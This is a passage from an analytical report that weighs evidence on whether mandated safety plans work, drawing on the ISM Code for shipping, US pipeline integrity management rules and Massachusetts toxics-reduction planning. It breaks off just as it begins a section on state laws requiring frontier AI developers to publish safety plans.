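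Crewing and training accounted for 28 per cent of the causes. Every crew held the legally required qualifications, but many lacked the skill to operate their ship or its equipment safely. In two reports, investigators criticised the master's understanding of how to anchor. Another 17 per cent came under the company's duty to check its own system, 14 per cent under the master's responsibility and authority, and 14 per cent under plans for shipboard operations.

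Auditors tend to find faults that differ from these causes. The table compares the causes with the faults that five recognised organisations recorded in ship audits between 2019 and 2023, as reported by the IMO.

| Part of the Code | Share of accident causes | Share of faults in ship audits |
|---|---|---|
| **Crewing and training** | 28.0% | 10.8% |
| **Plans for shipboard operations** | 13.6% | 16.3% |
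| **Maintenance** | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| **Emergency preparedness** | 2.5% | 10.7% |

An auditor can see a corroded valve or an overdue service record, but is unlikely to see how a master handles an anchor in a gale. That would explain why audits mostly find maintenance problems while accidents mostly involve crewing problems. Maintenance may also cause few accidents because auditors catch the faults in time. The audit and accident data are about a decade apart and cover different ships, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

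Neither set shows how well the Code works overall. Batalden and Sydnes did not study ships that avoided accidents, whose crews may have been just as inexperienced. They also note that investigators tend to find the kinds of causes they look for, and paid less attention to the Code in reports from the early years.

### IMO's own study

The IMO's staff commissioned the 2024 study to support possible changes to the Code. Four experts, including an Australian maritime official and a Swedish accident investigator, reviewed earlier research, interviewed 30 people from flag states, shipping companies, seafarers' organisations and other groups, and analysed 273 written answers from working seafarers. They also obtained audit records for 2019 to 2023 and port inspection records for Asia and the Pacific for 2013 to 2023.

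A panel found that a safety management system had contributed to 53 of 65 accidents, usually because it was incomplete or because people did not follow it. The panel found nearly all of its reports by searching an IMO database for accidents since 2010 whose entries mentioned safety management, so the search would have missed accidents in which nobody raised the subject. The result therefore does not mean that poor safety management contributes to 82 per cent of all accidents.

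The panel also judged that an inspector could have spotted the weakness beforehand in 37 of the 65 cases, and perhaps in another 13. The two experienced analysts who made this judgement already knew what had gone wrong, whereas an inspector on an ordinary visit would have to pick out the one weakness that mattered from everything else on board. The panel accepted that other analysts might have reached somewhat different conclusions.

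Its audit data are better evidence of uneven enforcement. One recognised organisation found breaches of the Code in about 9 per cent of its audits and another in 45 to 50 per cent, while most of the others found them in 20 to 30 per cent. This fivefold gap suggests that some auditors are much stricter than others, though their customers may also differ. A shipping company may therefore get the same certificate as a competitor after a much less demanding audit.

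The number of port inspections in Asia and the Pacific that found breaches of the Code fell from 2,329 in 2013 to 1,190 in 2023. Inspectors detained 25 per cent of the ships in breach in 2013 and 38 per cent in 2023, so the number detained fell less sharply, from about 580 to about 450. Either fewer ships had minor breaches or inspectors had stopped recording many of them.

Most of the groups interviewed thought the Code had raised safety standards, and several praised it for making managers ashore answer for what happens on board. The panel did not try to estimate how many accidents the Code had prevented. It reviewed earlier studies and found most of them inconclusive about the Code's specific benefits.

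The panel's recommendations therefore concern how to make the Code work better. It proposed that flag states supervise recognised organisations more closely, and that auditors go on board and watch emergency drills. It also wanted companies to assess the risks before deciding how many crew a ship needs, and suggested a procedure for reporting breaches to the authorities. Where a separate company manages a ship, the panel suggested requiring the owner to pay for enough resources to run it safely. The IMO's staff sent the report to its Maritime Safety Committee in September 2024 and asked the committee to note the information. They added that the conclusions did not represent the views of the staff or member states.

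## Did integrity management rules reduce pipeline accidents?

The American pipeline rules are easier to evaluate than the shipping code because they cover only part of the network, so the rest can serve as a comparison group. Significant accidents on pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids fell by 20 per cent after the rules took effect, but they had been falling before. Accidents on gas transmission pipelines, which carry gas over long distances at high pressure, did not fall. On the covered parts of the gas network, failures that the required inspections can detect are somewhat rarer than elsewhere, but other accidents are about twice as common per mile.

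### What operators must do

In December 2000 RSPA, the transport agency then in charge of pipelines, issued a rule for large operators of hazardous-liquid pipelines, *Pipeline Safety* (2000). The agency acted after ruptures in places such as Bellingham, Washington, and Edison, New Jersey. Similar rules followed for smaller liquid operators in 2002 and gas transmission operators in 2003. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) now enforces all three.

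An operator must first identify the pipeline segments in "high consequence areas", where a failure would do the most damage. For liquid pipelines, these are populated areas, navigable waterways and places unusually sensitive to pollution. For gas pipelines, only the risk to people counts. To find the segments the rule covers, a gas operator can draw a circle around each point on its line, with a radius based on the pipe's diameter and pressure, and count the buildings inside.

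The operator then identifies what threatens each covered segment, such as corrosion, bad welds, careless digging or mistakes by its own staff, and inspects the pipe. It can send a device with sensors through the line (in-line inspection), raise the pressure to see whether the pipe holds, or use direct assessment, which means surveying the line from above ground and digging it up at a few selected spots. It must repair the defects it finds, consider other precautions such as automatic shut-off valves, and later repeat the process.

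Operators decide which threats matter and how to look for them, but the rules set the timetable. Liquid operators had seven years to inspect all their covered segments and must reinspect them at least every five years. For gas, Congress set an inspection deadline of December 2012 and a seven-year reinspection interval, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit office. The rules also specified which defects operators had to repair and how soon. Some members of RSPA's advisory committee had doubted that inspectors could enforce a broad duty to have a program, and the agency made the final rule more specific.

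An inspection every five years could therefore prevent accidents even if the operator's own analysis were worthless. Comparing accidents by cause offers a rough way to separate the effect of the inspections from that of the analysis. The required inspections mainly find corrosion and defective pipe or welds. They do little to prevent equipment failures, operating mistakes or excavation damage, so preventing those depends more on the precautions that the operator's analysis suggests.

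### Liquid pipelines after the rule

PHMSA's *Hazardous Liquid Integrity Management Progress Report* (2011) compares the eight years before large operators had to identify their covered segments with the eight years after. It counts significant accidents, which include larger spills and any accident that kills or hospitalizes someone, causes a fire or costs at least $50,000 in 1984 dollars. The last row of the table is the difference between the first two.

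| Significant accidents a year | 1994–2001 | 2002–09 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All causes** | 150 | 120 | −20% |
| **Corrosion** | 35 | 30 | −14% |
| **All other causes** | 115 | 90 | −22% |

The overall fall in accidents is much too large to be chance. But if the inspections had caused it, corrosion accidents should have fallen by more than the rest. They fell by less, from about 280 in the first eight years to about 240 in the second eight, a difference that could be chance.

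Better planning is unlikely to explain the larger fall in other accidents. After its inspections, PHMSA reported that operators had met their deadlines for inspecting pipelines but still needed to put more effort into risk analysis and into precautions other than repairs, the parts of the program most likely to prevent those accidents.

PHMSA's chart shows accidents trending downwards throughout the period since 1990, so some of the fall would probably have happened without the rule. But large operators had until September 2004 to inspect half of their covered mileage, so counting 2002 and 2003 as years under the rule makes its effect look smaller than it was. PHMSA could not calculate accident rates per mile for the earlier period because liquid operators began reporting their mileage only in 2004.

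The volume spilled fell by 32 per cent overall and 19 per cent for corrosion, more than the number of accidents did. A few large spills can greatly change these totals. In 2006 a corroded tank in Oklahoma spilled 49,000 barrels, and the required inspections examine pipe, not tanks. In July 2010, just after PHMSA's comparison ends, a corroded pipeline burst at Marshall, Michigan, and spilled about 20,000 barrels of crude oil. According to *PHMSA Oversight of Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Operators' Integrity Management Programs* (2012), the accidents of 2005 to 2010 that the required inspections should be able to prevent cost $852 million to clean up. Marshall accounted for $550 million of that.

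The number of repairs is the clearest sign that the rule changed what operators did. By January 2011, operators had immediately repaired more than 7,600 serious defects on covered segments and fixed another 28,000 within 60 or 180 days. They had also inspected more than 80 per cent of the liquid network, although the rule required only 44 per cent.

However, the number of repairs is a poor measure of accidents prevented. Operators make more than 700 immediate repairs alone each year, while the whole network had about 150 significant accidents a year before the rule. Most of the repaired defects would not have caused a significant accident within a year or two, and operators would have found some of them without the rule.

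API (2025), a report by the American Petroleum Institute and another trade association, uses government data to show that liquid pipeline incidents affecting people or the environment have fallen by 13 per cent since 2020, while deliveries have risen by more than 15 per cent. The rule was nearly 20 years old by 2020, so this decline is weak evidence of its effect.

### Gas pipelines after the rule

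The first reports on the gas rule were encouraging. *Gas Pipeline Safety*, GAO's 2006 testimony to Congress, reported that operators had inspected about 6,700 miles of pipeline by the end of 2005 and made 338 immediate repairs, or one for every 20 miles. Some operators had never inspected their pipelines this way before, and might not have done so for years without the rule.

But GAO's *Natural Gas Pipeline Safety*, from the same year, reported that 182 of the 241 operators that had begun inspecting had found only minor problems, even though they had to start with their riskiest segments. GAO saw this as a good sign about the condition of the pipes. It also means there was less for the rule to fix than regulators may have feared. GAO was told by 20 of 23 operators that had worked out how often they needed to reinspect for corrosion that they could safely wait ten years or more between inspections.

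The accident figures did not improve. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, studied the gas rule after ten years. Its report, *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015), gives yearly counts of significant incidents ("incident" is the gas industry's word for an accident). The last row of the table is calculated from the average of 61 a year for 2010–2022 in a 2024 GAO report, also titled *Gas Pipeline Safety*.

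| Period | Significant gas transmission incidents a year |
|---|---|
| **1994–2003, before the rule** | 38 |
| **2004–13** | 57 |
| **2014–22** | about 62 |

The network grew by only 2 per cent between 1994 and 2013, so its growth does not explain the increase. Higher prices may explain some of it by pushing more incidents over the $50,000 threshold. Deaths are too rare and too concentrated to show whether the rules worked, since 25 of the 39 between 1994 and 2013 occurred in 2000 and 2010.

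The NTSB observed that the incident rate rose before 2004 and then levelled off. The rule could have caused this, but national totals cannot show whether it did, because covered segments make up only 7 per cent of gas transmission mileage and had 11 per cent of the incidents in 2010–13. Preventing every incident on those segments would have cut the national total by only about a tenth.

### Covered and uncovered segments

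A direct comparison of the two parts of the gas network is more informative. The table uses NTSB's yearly incident counts and mileage for 2010 to 2013. Rates are incidents per 1,000 miles a year, and the brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated assuming incidents are independent.

| Cause | Covered segments | Uncovered segments | Covered rate compared with uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
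| **All causes** | 42 incidents, rate 0.52 | 333 incidents, rate 0.30 | +76% (+28 to +142) |
| **Corrosion and defective pipe or welds** | 5 incidents, rate 0.06 | 95 incidents, rate 0.09 | −27% (−70 to +80) |
| **All other causes** | 37 incidents, rate 0.46 | 238 incidents, rate 0.21 | +117% (+53 to +207) |

The result in the first row is more likely due to the location of covered segments than to the rule making pipelines more dangerous. These segments run near people, so more digging goes on around them, and a failure is more likely to injure somebody or do enough damage to count as a reportable incident.

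The rate of incidents caused by corrosion and defective pipe or welds was only 27 per cent lower on covered segments than on others, and with just five such incidents there, the true difference could be a large reduction or even an increase. NTSB concluded that the inspections appear to work because these causes accounted for 12 per cent of incidents on covered segments and 28 per cent on the others, but shares can mislead, as in the study of Greek ships.

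Even so, the rule's effect may be larger than 27 per cent. Incidents from other causes were 2.2 times as common on covered segments as on uncovered ones. If the same were true of corrosion and defective pipe, covered segments would have had about 15 such incidents instead of five, and the rule would have prevented two-thirds of them. That estimate is probably too high, because a city's building sites cause digging accidents but do not make pipes rust. Some upward adjustment is still reasonable, because a corrosion failure near houses is also more likely to cause enough damage to be reported.

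Older safety rules bias the comparison in the other direction. For decades, federal standards have required stronger pipe or lower pressure where more people live nearby. A pipeline in the most densely populated type of area may run at no more than 40 per cent of the stress at which its steel begins to deform permanently, compared with 72 per cent in open country. Corrosion must go deeper to make such a pipe fail, so covered segments may have had fewer corrosion failures even before 2004.

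The two groups also differ in who regulates them. State inspectors usually oversee pipelines that stay within one state, which account for about 59 per cent of covered mileage, compared with 36 per cent of the whole gas network.

A difference-in-differences study would need incident rates from before the rule, but operators began reporting their covered mileage only in 2010, six years after it took effect. Because the earlier rate on covered segments is unknown, NTSB's data are not enough to support its statement that the rule has "kept the rate of corrosion failures and material failures of pipe or welds low."

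For liquid pipelines, the comparison would probably understate the rule's effect, because uncovered segments also gained some of the benefit. A device with sensors inspects uncovered segments on its way through a pipeline to covered ones. This is probably one reason operators inspected nearly twice as much of the liquid network as the rule required.

NTSB found that on covered segments of the gas network, incidents that inspections cannot prevent increased between 2010 and 2013. Total incidents on those segments rose from 6 in 2010 to 14 in 2012, then fell to 12 in 2013, but the numbers are small and the reporting criteria changed in 2011. Together with the liquid pipeline figures, this gives little reason to think that operators' own risk analysis has made pipelines safer. The evidence that inspections have done so is stronger, though still weak.

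### San Bruno

On 9 September 2010 a gas pipeline burst in a residential area of San Bruno, California. The gas caught fire, killing eight people, destroying 38 homes and damaging another 70. The line's owner, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), had an integrity management program that covered the segment that burst, and had inspected that segment the year before.

The pipe dated from 1956 and had a badly welded seam, with a flaw that would have been visible when the pipe was new. The flaw grew over the decades, and the pipe split open when the pressure rose during poorly planned electrical maintenance.

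PG&E's program failed at the analysis stage. PG&E did not list manufacturing defects as a threat to the segment because its database had incomplete and inaccurate information about the pipe. It listed external corrosion and chose direct assessment, a method that can find only corrosion. A pressure test or an in-line inspection might have found the bad weld. NTSB also found that PG&E had ignored seam cracks it already knew about, and that its reviews of the program were superficial and led to no improvement.

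San Bruno is therefore only partly a case of paper compliance. PG&E had the required documents and carried out the required inspection, but the underlying records were wrong and nobody checked them properly. The California regulator responsible for checking the program also missed these faults. NTSB also criticised the 132-page federal list of questions that inspectors used, which one state inspector described as "basically a paper audit". Of 22 state inspectors who answered a survey, only three said that their state had a standard set of follow-up questions that would lead them to examine an operator's actual data.

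PG&E was not the only operator to make this kind of mistake. Between 2010 and 2013, pipe on covered segments failed in five incidents from kinds of damage that an inspection might find. Operators had used direct assessment on four of the five and in-line inspection on none. In three of the four, they had used only direct assessment, which cannot detect the cause of those failures.

NTSB recommended that PHMSA stop accepting direct assessment as the only inspection method. In-line inspection finds more defects per mile, but many older pipelines cannot accommodate the inspection device, and operators do not always use it where they can. NTSB looked at significant incidents on pipelines that could take the device without much difficulty and found that interstate operators had used it on 32 of 53 segments and intrastate operators on three of 26. These pipelines had failed, so they may not be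 typical.

### The rules since 2019

PHMSA has responded mainly by adding fixed requirements and extending inspections to more of the network. In October 2019 it published separate rules for liquid and gas pipelines. The liquid rule, PHMSA (2019), extends in-line inspection requirements beyond high consequence areas. The gas rule extends inspections to some less populated areas and makes operators confirm the maximum safe pressure of certain pipelines that lack reliable records, a weakness that the San Bruno explosion had exposed.

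According to GAO's 2024 report, the gas rule more than doubled the mileage that operators must inspect, adding 24,000 miles for a total of nearly 46,000. The added segments provide a new comparison group, because their incident data go back well before 2019. But at the 2010–13 rate for uncovered segments, 24,000 miles would have only about two incidents a year from corrosion and defective pipe or welds. Even if the inspections halved that number, detecting the effect would take decades.

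A second gas rule followed in August 2022. It tightened corrosion control and added repair requirements, including some based on the pressure at which a damaged pipe is likely to fail. PHMSA did not enforce most of it until February 2024.

In July 2026 PHMSA proposed changing the repair criteria again, with public comments due by 8 September (PHMSA 2026). The proposal's main purpose is to judge defects on liquid pipelines by calculated strength as well as size, and to revise the similar criteria for gas pipelines. The original rules relied mostly on measurements such as crack depth, partly because the inspection tools of the time could not support anything better. PHMSA now thinks these criteria have forced operators to dig up and repair sound pipe.

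Under the proposal for liquid pipelines, an operator would estimate the pressure at which a corroded or cracked pipe would fail and divide it by the maximum pressure at which the pipe may run. A result of 1.1 or less would require an immediate response, and a result above 1.1 but no higher than 1.39 would require a response within a year. For a pipeline with a limit of 800 pounds per square inch, these thresholds correspond to estimated failure pressures of 880 and 1,112. Depth limits would still apply, and a crack through 70 per cent of the pipe wall would require an immediate response whatever the result of the calculation.

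The thresholds would still be fixed standards, but more would depend on the operator's own analysis. That could make repairs better targeted, but it also means an error in the operator's records, like the one at PG&E, could make a dangerous defect look safe. To limit this risk, the proposal would require experts to do the analysis and to allow for uncertainty in the measurements.

Pipeline companies mostly supported the change when PHMSA asked for views in 2025, though smaller operators wanted to keep the depth limits because the calculations can be costly. The Pipeline Safety Trust, a campaign group, and the association of state pipeline inspectors both warned against reducing safety margins. The inspectors' association credited the existing rules with a declining rate of accidents, but the figures show a decline only for liquid pipelines, not gas, and its cause is uncertain.

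### Has the regulator defined success?

PHMSA publishes a lot of data but has not said what result would count as success. Its *National Pipeline Performance Measures* page lists the measures the agency tracks, including large liquid spills in high consequence areas and accidents per mile that affect people or the environment. PHMSA developed the measures for oil and fuel pipelines in 2017 with the industry and the Pipeline Safety Trust. For gas pipelines, *GT IM Performance Measures* covers significant incidents, failures and leaks per covered mile, as well as repairs. Neither page sets a target.

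GAO's *Pipeline Safety* (2021) found that PHMSA had no performance measures for judging whether the 2019 liquid rule was improving safety. Such measures would normally include a target and a date for reaching it. PHMSA officials said the data did not exist yet because some of the rule's deadlines were years away. GAO replied that other deadlines were sooner and that PHMSA could start with data it already collected. The Department of Transportation agreed with GAO's recommendation to develop the measures.

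PHMSA estimates that the 2026 proposal would save operators between $363 million and $390 million a year. It expects the change to make pipelines safer, but here too its summary of costs and benefits does not include an estimate of how many accidents the change would prevent.

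## Are the plans good, and are they carried out?

A planning law can fail because the plan is poor or because nobody follows it. At San Bruno, PG&E's program failed to identify the bad weld, and panels reviewing ship accidents often found that crews had ignored procedures. Researchers have studied both failures by surveying firms, collecting official records and, in one case, working at sea. Many firms find something useful in their first plan. But officials seldom check how good plans are, and even well-run companies fill in some paperwork only for the auditor.

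### Scoring a plan

A researcher can score a plan by reading it against a list of items. Each item might earn two points if the plan is specific, one if it is vague and none if it says nothing. For the solvent factory, the list might look like this:

| Item | Specific (2 points) | Vague (1 point) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazards covered** | Pounds of solvent lost from the bath, the vents and the drums | "Solvent emissions" |
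| **Goals** | Lose 20% less solvent within a year | "Reduce losses" |
| **Named duties** | The shift supervisor closes the lid | "Staff will close the lid" |
| **Deadlines** | Fit a new lid by 1 March | "As soon as practicable" |
| **Monitoring** | Weigh the drums every Friday | "Review regularly" |

Two people should score each plan separately, because they may disagree about what counts as vague.

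A complete plan can score well and still be wrong, and a scorer who never visits the factory cannot tell. Suppose a consultant who hasn't talked to the workers sells the factory a standard plan. The plan could earn all ten points without mentioning the lid that somebody leaves off over lunch. A note from the workers saying only that the lid is off from twelve to one might earn two points but save more solvent.

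Researchers can measure how well a firm carries out its plan by the share of promised measures it completes on time. This method favours firms that promise less. A factory that promises ten measures and completes six scores 60 per cent, while one that promises two and completes both scores 100 per cent.

State pollution-planning laws contain similar lists. NEWMOA's *Pollution Prevention Progress in the Northeast* (1998), a report by an association of state environmental officials, says that plans typically have four parts: a review of the plant's processes, a list of ways to cut pollution, a ranking of those options by feasibility and cost with a schedule for adopting them, and a record of what the plant carries out.

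According to GAO's *Pollution Prevention* (1994), Massachusetts and New Jersey also require plants to draw up a material balance, which tracks raw materials from the start of a process to the end. This makes hazards harder to miss. Any solvent that a plant buys but does not send away in drums must have escaped, even if nobody has noticed a leak. The planner then knows how much solvent to look for, though not where it went.

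### Who reads the plans

Many state laws encouraged planning without requiring it. *Pollution Prevention and Waste Reduction Planning* (Geiser, 1992) reports that 26 states had recently passed pollution-prevention laws. The laws in 20 of those states described a plan for each plant, and 14 required one.

In August 1992 GAO sent a questionnaire to all 105 state pollution-prevention programs it could identify, and 88 replied. Most offered only advice and education, but 17 were regulatory. Of those 17, nine required firms to submit plans, nine required reports on what firms had done, and eight required reports on how much waste they had cut. GAO concluded that planning and implementation were at least partly unmonitored, and that most programs could not track the results of the actions they recommended. The survey took place before Massachusetts plants had to finish their first plans.

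NEWMOA later studied four northeastern states with planning laws. Only New York had the power to review and approve plans and to make plants carry out the measures they had chosen. The other three generally left plans at the plant, where some officials could read them. New York's approach takes a lot of staff time. By 1996 the state had received 480 plans, 666 annual status reports and 430 updates. At one working day each, reading them would take one person about seven years.

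It is unclear whether that work reduced waste. New York estimated that its plants' reduction measures had cut hazardous waste by 17.7 per cent between 1990 and 1995. Maine and Vermont, which did not approve plans, reported falls of 26 per cent over about six years and 20 per cent over two years respectively. These figures are hard to compare because New York estimated the effect of particular measures, while Maine and Vermont reported total changes, which could include the effects of plant closures. None of the three states had a comparison group.

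Reviewers also need a standard to judge plans by. Campbell and Levenstein (2001) interviewed Massachusetts planners, who ranged from "active planners", who led real changes at their plants, to "resistant planners", who did not promote true reductions. They argued that the state's lack of clear standards for plan quality had limited the law's success, as Massey (2011) recounts in *Program assessment at the 20 year mark*.

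NEWMOA thinks success often depends more on managers' commitment than on a plan's technical quality. That is plausible and fits the doubts participants at the Harvard conference had about legislating commitment. But NEWMOA does not compare plans' scores with later results. Massachusetts officials could do so by scoring a random sample of plans and tracking byproduct at the same plants for several years.

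### What Massachusetts firms did with their plans

In mid-1996 TURI surveyed 434 plants under the Massachusetts law. The table, based on NEWMOA's account, shows changes per unit of output since 1990. It compares plants that had carried out at least a few of their planned projects, or intended to, with plants that had carried out none.

| | Carried out some projects, or intended to | Carried out none |
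|---|---|---|
| **Cut byproduct** | 61% | At most 39% |
| **Cut toxic chemical use** | 67% | At most 34% |

Firms that carried out projects had better records, but the gap does not measure what the projects achieved. Firms that act on their plans may be better managed in other ways. The group counted as carrying out projects also includes firms that had not yet done anything, which would make the gap look smaller. Up to a third or more of the plants that had carried out no projects improved anyway, so a plant's progress does not show that it followed its plan.

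Twelve years later TURI commissioned another survey from the consultancy Abt Associates, which wrote to all 561 plants that had filed reports for 2006, received 196 replies, and interviewed 18 of the respondents.

| | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| **Always or usually found new options when writing a first plan** | 70% |
| **Frequently used better operation and maintenance** | 63% |
| **Frequently replaced a toxic input** | 46% |
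| **Saved money through projects since 2000** | 41% |
| **Made a capital investment for a project, 2000–06** | 39% |

Firms that had taken some action had more reason to reply to the survey. If none of the 365 plants that did not reply had invested, the share that invested would be 14 per cent instead of 39. Massey works for TURI, which runs part of the program, although TURI received the answers without names. Many respondents had no records or memory of earlier years, and 45 per cent of the plants had been reporting for more than a decade, so their accounts of a first plan may be rough.

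The survey does not show how many firms planned only to comply. Thirty per cent did not usually find new options in their first plan, but some of them may have looked hard for them. Nine per cent said that management gave the projects low priority, though few managers would admit this even in an anonymous survey. One respondent, whose company sold chemicals, objected to having to plan at all because the program "essentially reduces our business".

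Firms also dropped projects for practical reasons. Technical problems had stopped projects at 62 per cent of plants, cost at 55 per cent, worries about product quality at 49 per cent and customers' requirements at 45 per cent. One plant tried galvanising with zinc that contained less lead, got a worse coating and went back to the old metal. Another could not replace cadmium because the Department of Defense specified it for aircraft and parachute parts. A plant that tests an option and rejects it has done what the law requires, but a count of completed projects would not distinguish it from a plant that never tried.

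Firms carried out some projects for reasons other than the plan. Several electronics makers cut their use of lead because the European Union restricted it in their products. One of them used its Massachusetts plan to organise the change, which may have made it cheaper or faster.

Firms most often made the cheapest kinds of change. The technique they used most, better operation and maintenance, is among those that Ranson and colleagues found reduced releases the least. A third of the capital investments in the survey cost less than $10,000, and 74 per cent cost less than $100,000. This supports the earlier suspicion that planning laws mainly produce small projects, though cheap projects can still be effective.

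Massey found that plans became less productive with repetition, although nearly all respondents still sometimes found useful options in later rounds. In the 1997 evaluation, 67 per cent of firms reported savings from their projects, compared with 41 per cent in 2008. The share reporting better worker health and safety fell from 66 to 51 per cent. O'Rourke and Lee had warned in 2004 that the program might plateau once willing firms had made their changes and the rest kept filing plans without acting. The later survey could also have covered more of the difficult cases, if successful firms had left the program by falling below its reporting thresholds.

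Even firms that ask for advice often don't follow it. Between 1990 and 1996, northeastern state programs made about 9,000 recommendations during visits to firms, and the firms carried out at least 44 per cent. A planning law that got firms to carry out half of their worthwhile options would therefore be working fairly well.

### Training in small Californian companies

California's safety program rule is supposed to change what employees know and do, and small employers often need help to comply. The REACH OUT course prepared people to train others at their own companies. *Evaluation of a Worksite Injury and Illness Prevention Program* covers eight companies from a larger study of 151 small businesses in Southern California. Researchers walked through the workplaces and surveyed employees roughly two months before the trained group took the course, and again a year later.

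Employees at companies that complied more fully noticed more safety meetings and training, knew more about health and safety, and had better health outcomes. The study therefore linked companies' compliance to the rule's intended effects on workers, which neither the Massachusetts surveys nor RAND's injury figures could do.

An effect can shrink at each of these steps. Suppose a company's compliance score rises by 40 points, and the gains in training, knowledge and health are each half the size of the one before. Employees' health score would then rise by only 5 points. An evaluator who measured health alone could easily miss a program that had greatly improved training.

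But eight companies are too few to establish the size of any effect, however many employees answered. Companies that comply well may treat their workers better in other ways, and employees who like their employer may report both more training and better health. All the companies were also subject to the rule, and some had help from a course. The comparison shows that compliance can reach workers in a small business, but not how often the rule makes that happen without a course.

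### Checklists at sea

Asking people whether a safety system works can give a misleading answer. In 2004–05 the IMO gathered 3,109 questionnaires on the International Safety Management Code, and between 96 and 99 per cent of respondents called it useful. The expert group in charge did not believe the result, which it attributed to a biased sample, and suggested sending researchers into the field.

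Between 2006 and 2009, Bhattacharya studied two tanker companies with offices in Europe for *The effectiveness of the ISM Code* (2012). Both had good reputations, carried oil for large companies such as BP and Shell, and had few ships detained in port. Bhattacharya interviewed 20 office staff and 67 seafarers, spent 49 days on four ships and kept a diary of what the crews did.

Both companies held all the certificates they needed, and their managers considered the safety management systems robust. Seafarers in both companies said they relied on experience and dismissed the official system. Officers on all four ships spent several hours a week on forms, often in the evening or while on watch. They filled in some forms long after the job and falsified others. One officer on watch was completing the planning forms for a voyage the ship had already finished.

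The companies' audits encouraged this. Managers could not see what happened at sea, so they treated complete paperwork as proof of safe work. An auditor who was also his company's safety manager told Bhattacharya, "Checking documentation is in fact the only thing I do." He would therefore have judged a crew that worked safely but left a form blank to be worse than one that worked unsafely but filled in every form.

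These were better-than-average companies, so paper compliance is probably at least as common elsewhere. The crews also knew that a researcher was aboard, which may have made them more careful. But Bhattacharya's conclusion that the Code had effectively failed goes too far. The ships' safety records were at least as good as their companies' averages, and the study did not compare accidents with and without the Code. The Code could still have helped in other ways, for example by making managers on shore pay for maintenance. Still, the interviews and the diary show that completed checklists are poor evidence that crews follow procedures.

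### Do audits and port inspections improve each other's results?

If a safety management system works, a company should learn from the faults that inspectors find. Lee (2016) tested this in a master's dissertation, *A study on the effectiveness of the ISM Code*, by pairing ships' safety audits with their port inspections. In one group of ships the audit came first, and in the other the inspection did. Lee compared the number and type of faults over intervals of 180 and 365 days.

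Audits had a positive effect on most parts of the safety management system, but only after the longer interval. Port inspections had an effect sooner but on fewer parts, mainly maintenance and documentation, where audits were weak. Lee concluded that the Code was "partially working" and that more attention should go to whether companies had properly corrected the faults found in port.

The pattern makes sense. A port inspector can keep a ship from sailing, so a company has good reason to replace a broken valve at once, whereas improving its training after an auditor criticises it takes months.

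However, some of the improvement could be regression to the mean, and the better documentation results could reflect crews tidying their files after an inspection. Lee's dissertation measures later faults, not accidents, so it is evidence about whether companies correct their systems but does not establish how much safer the ships became.

### Why plans stay on paper

Standard plans are one cause. The two tanker companies used the same procedures across their fleets, partly because crews changed every few months and managers wanted everyone to work the same way. A chief officer complained that the system listed the checks to make before cleaning a tank, which everyone knew, but not what to do when something went wrong. Engineers on one ship instead used their own manual, which had diagrams of that ship's pipes and described problems earlier crews had met. The manual dated from before the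 company managed the ship, and the engineers kept it up to date.

The evidence against consultants is weaker. The Massachusetts survey had separate questions for 36 planners licensed to work for more than one plant. Of these, 28 per cent said that managers gave toxics projects low priority, compared with 9 per cent of the people who answered for a single plant. The number of clients could explain the whole gap, because a planner with several clients is more likely to have met at least one reluctant manager. If 9 per cent of plants have such managers, a planner with three or four clients has a 25 to 31 per cent chance of having worked for one. The gap could also arise because consultants work for less committed firms or speak more freely.

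Fear of blame keeps hazards out of plans as well as accident reports. Both tanker companies promised not to blame people who reported incidents. But their report forms listed causes such as failure to follow rules and lack of ability, and some managers admitted that they looked for the person at fault. Seafarers responded by not reporting incidents. One chief officer said that his ship reported only damage and injuries. If such a ship had 20 near misses and one injury in a year, its managers would learn only of the injury and would revise the safety system without knowing about the near misses.

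Short contracts make it riskier to speak up. Ordinary crew members sat silently through safety meetings and said that talking too much could lead to a bad remark on their appraisal and lose them the next contract. One ship superintendent instead put their silence down to poor English, lack of training or their nationality. Bhattacharya traces the weak involvement of crews to insecure jobs, lack of trust and the near absence of unions, and cites a study of 627 seafarers on car carriers, 96 per cent of whom were on fixed short-term contracts.

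Some Massachusetts plants benefited from the duty to ask their employees for ideas. At one plant, workers who handled drums of caustic solution suggested a bulk tank, which ended the handling of at least 2,500 drums a year, reduced exposure to the chemical and saved $70,000 annually. But Massey's examples come from firms that chose to describe them, so they can't be used to estimate how often the duty to consult produces anything.

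### What a poor plan can still do

Sceptics can reasonably say that much of this planning is mere paperwork. Defenders of planning laws reply that even a poor plan can teach a firm about its own operations or give an inspector something to enforce.

The Massachusetts surveys support the first reply. The share of plants that described themselves as very involved in tracking their waste rose from 49 per cent before 1990 to 89 per cent in 1996. The share very involved in assigning environmental costs to particular products rose from 21 to 52 per cent. The earlier figures rely on the plants' recollections, and the Act required annual reports as well as plans, so the increases cannot all be attributed to planning. Among planners who also worked with firms the Act did not cover, 83 per cent said that their knowledge of toxics reduction helped in that work.

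Repeating a plan can help when technology changes. Some firms that cleaned metal could not switch from solvents to water in the mid-1990s, but better sealed cleaning machines came out later in the decade. One plant that had been in the program since 1990 bought such machines in 2001 and cut its use of trichloroethylene from more than ten tons a year to less than one. It might have bought them without a planning duty, but the duty gave it a regular occasion to look for alternatives.

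TURI estimated that firms had spent $10.1 million preparing plans by 1996, or about $17,000 for each of the roughly 600 plants under the Act. It put their total costs under the Act, including fees and investment, at $76.6 million and their savings at $88.2 million. The net saving depends on crediting the Act with projects that some firms would have done anyway. If the savings were 14 per cent lower, the firms as a group would have lost money, not counting any benefit to workers and neighbours.

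The evidence for the second reply depends on what inspectors enforce. Lee's results suggest that ships correct faults when somebody checks, and do so fastest when the inspector can detain the ship. But RAND's results on citations suggest that checking only for a written plan does little. A tanker inspector could therefore ask an officer to demonstrate the checks done before tank cleaning, then compare the demonstration with the signed form.

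## What do laws on frontier AI safety plans require, and how have developers complied?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. New York will do so from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2028. The European Union covers the same companies through its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice. The three state laws set no minimum standard for the plans, and developers can rewrite their plans at any time. Outsiders have given the developers' safety practices poor grades, but most of those grades concern voluntary promises, and there is little public evidence yet on whether developers comply with the laws.

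### The four regimes compared

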